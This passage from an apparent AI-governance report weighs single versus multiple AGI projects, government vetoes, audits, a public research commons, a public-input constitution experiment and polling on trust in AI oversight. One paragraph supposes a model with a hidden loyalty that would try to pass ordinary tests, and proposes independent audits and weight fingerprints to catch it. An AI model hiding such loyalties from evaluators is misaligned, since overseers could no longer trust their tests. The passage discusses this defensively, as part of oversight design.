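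Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. The project could have checks and balances, but it might be able to ignore them once it was powerful enough.

In a reply to the forum version of the paper, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one reader compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and unsafe ones. The reader argued that the world should make as few draws as possible, because a single unsafe AI could be catastrophic. A co-author disagreed, replying that a single responsible developer might save everyone, for instance by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it.

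Suppose each project independently has a 40% chance of learning to build advanced AI safely:

| | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 40% | 92% |
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |

Five AI projects look much better than one if a single success can protect everybody, but much worse if a single failure can ruin everything. In practice the difference would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together.

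The reader doubted that a company would give competitors such a valuable discovery. The author thought that one good developer would matter more than one bad one for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end civilization. If that is right, the best number of developers could fall as AI becomes more capable. A government could prepare without merging any companies yet, by acquiring the power to stop training runs.

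### Remedies between the extremes

Some proposals would divide authority over AI. Forethought suggests contracts that give both the developer and the government a veto over especially dangerous projects. It also recommends that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes checks and balances among the public, the state, businesses and AI systems.

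The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed a weakness in relying on contracts to restrain a government. Forethought had expected a developer's terms to work as a restraint because the government could not change them alone. The Pentagon couldn't change Anthropic's terms, but it dropped the company and signed with OpenAI, which accepted use for "all lawful purposes". Using several suppliers protects against a hidden loyalty in one of them, but it makes any one supplier's veto easier to get around. Limits that the law required every supplier to include would not have this problem.

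Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, training data and code, because an AI with a hidden loyalty would try to pass ordinary tests. It also proposes a simpler check, in which the developer would make a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights right after training and store copies in several safe places. A later mismatch would show that someone had altered the model. The fingerprint can't reveal anything inserted during training, so auditors would still need to do the fuller examination. They would also need to be free of the industry's control, and it is uncertain whether they would be under the developers' planned Standards Authority.

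Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded partly with public money, where scientists could work with advanced models and large amounts of compute. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest developers, but it might not have to. Marciniak asks only whether universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Researchers using the commons could find errors, but they would have no power to stop a release. Public enthusiasm is modest. In a survey of Americans for Fathom's *AI Governance*, 36% said it was very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure.

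When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has sole access to the model, and any researcher with enough hardware can study it. But nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* describes a compromise in which the leading developer would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage without giving the weights to everyone, although thieves could also steal them from any buyer.

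### An experiment in public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an AI model's constitution, the list of principles that guides its training. The organizers chose people to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted online on statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

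The organizers turned the statements that had broad support into principles and left out those that divided the participants. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial answers and access for people with disabilities.

Researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

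The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But Anthropic helped design the process and decided which input to use, and the participants considered only how a model should behave, not whether the company should train or release it. A citizens' assembly, with members chosen by lot, could study the evidence on those questions, debate them and make recommendations. A developer could ignore the recommendations unless it had promised to respond or a law required it to.

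Public discussion can also make people more willing to accept AI. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta held workshops on Magic Notes, a transcription tool for social workers. Beforehand, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process, and afterwards 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how many people changed their minds.

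### Whom people trust to decide

Surveys of Americans show little support for leaving the decisions to companies. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

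"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, although most people surveyed thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

Anthropic's own survey was much larger. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and older in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic reported that only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

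Americans do not clearly trust the government more than companies on AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet the polling company Verasight found that Americans trusted the government to judge a model's safety twice as much as they trusted Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because people may prefer that the government judge a model rather than the company that made it, and still expect the government to do badly.

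Independent experts were the most popular choice in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Choice | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
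| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the UN | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Because people could pick three options, the 21% who chose AI companies include many who would not want companies to regulate AI alone. Experts can't regulate anyone until a government or company gives them the power.

Voters also like the idea of deciding for themselves. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which supporters of both parties said they would rather have the public than Silicon Valley billionaires decide how AI develops. The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, and the comparison with billionaires favors almost any alternative. AI also came last among the 13 issues that voters said they cared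 about. Concern about AI may be rising, though. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress grew from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.
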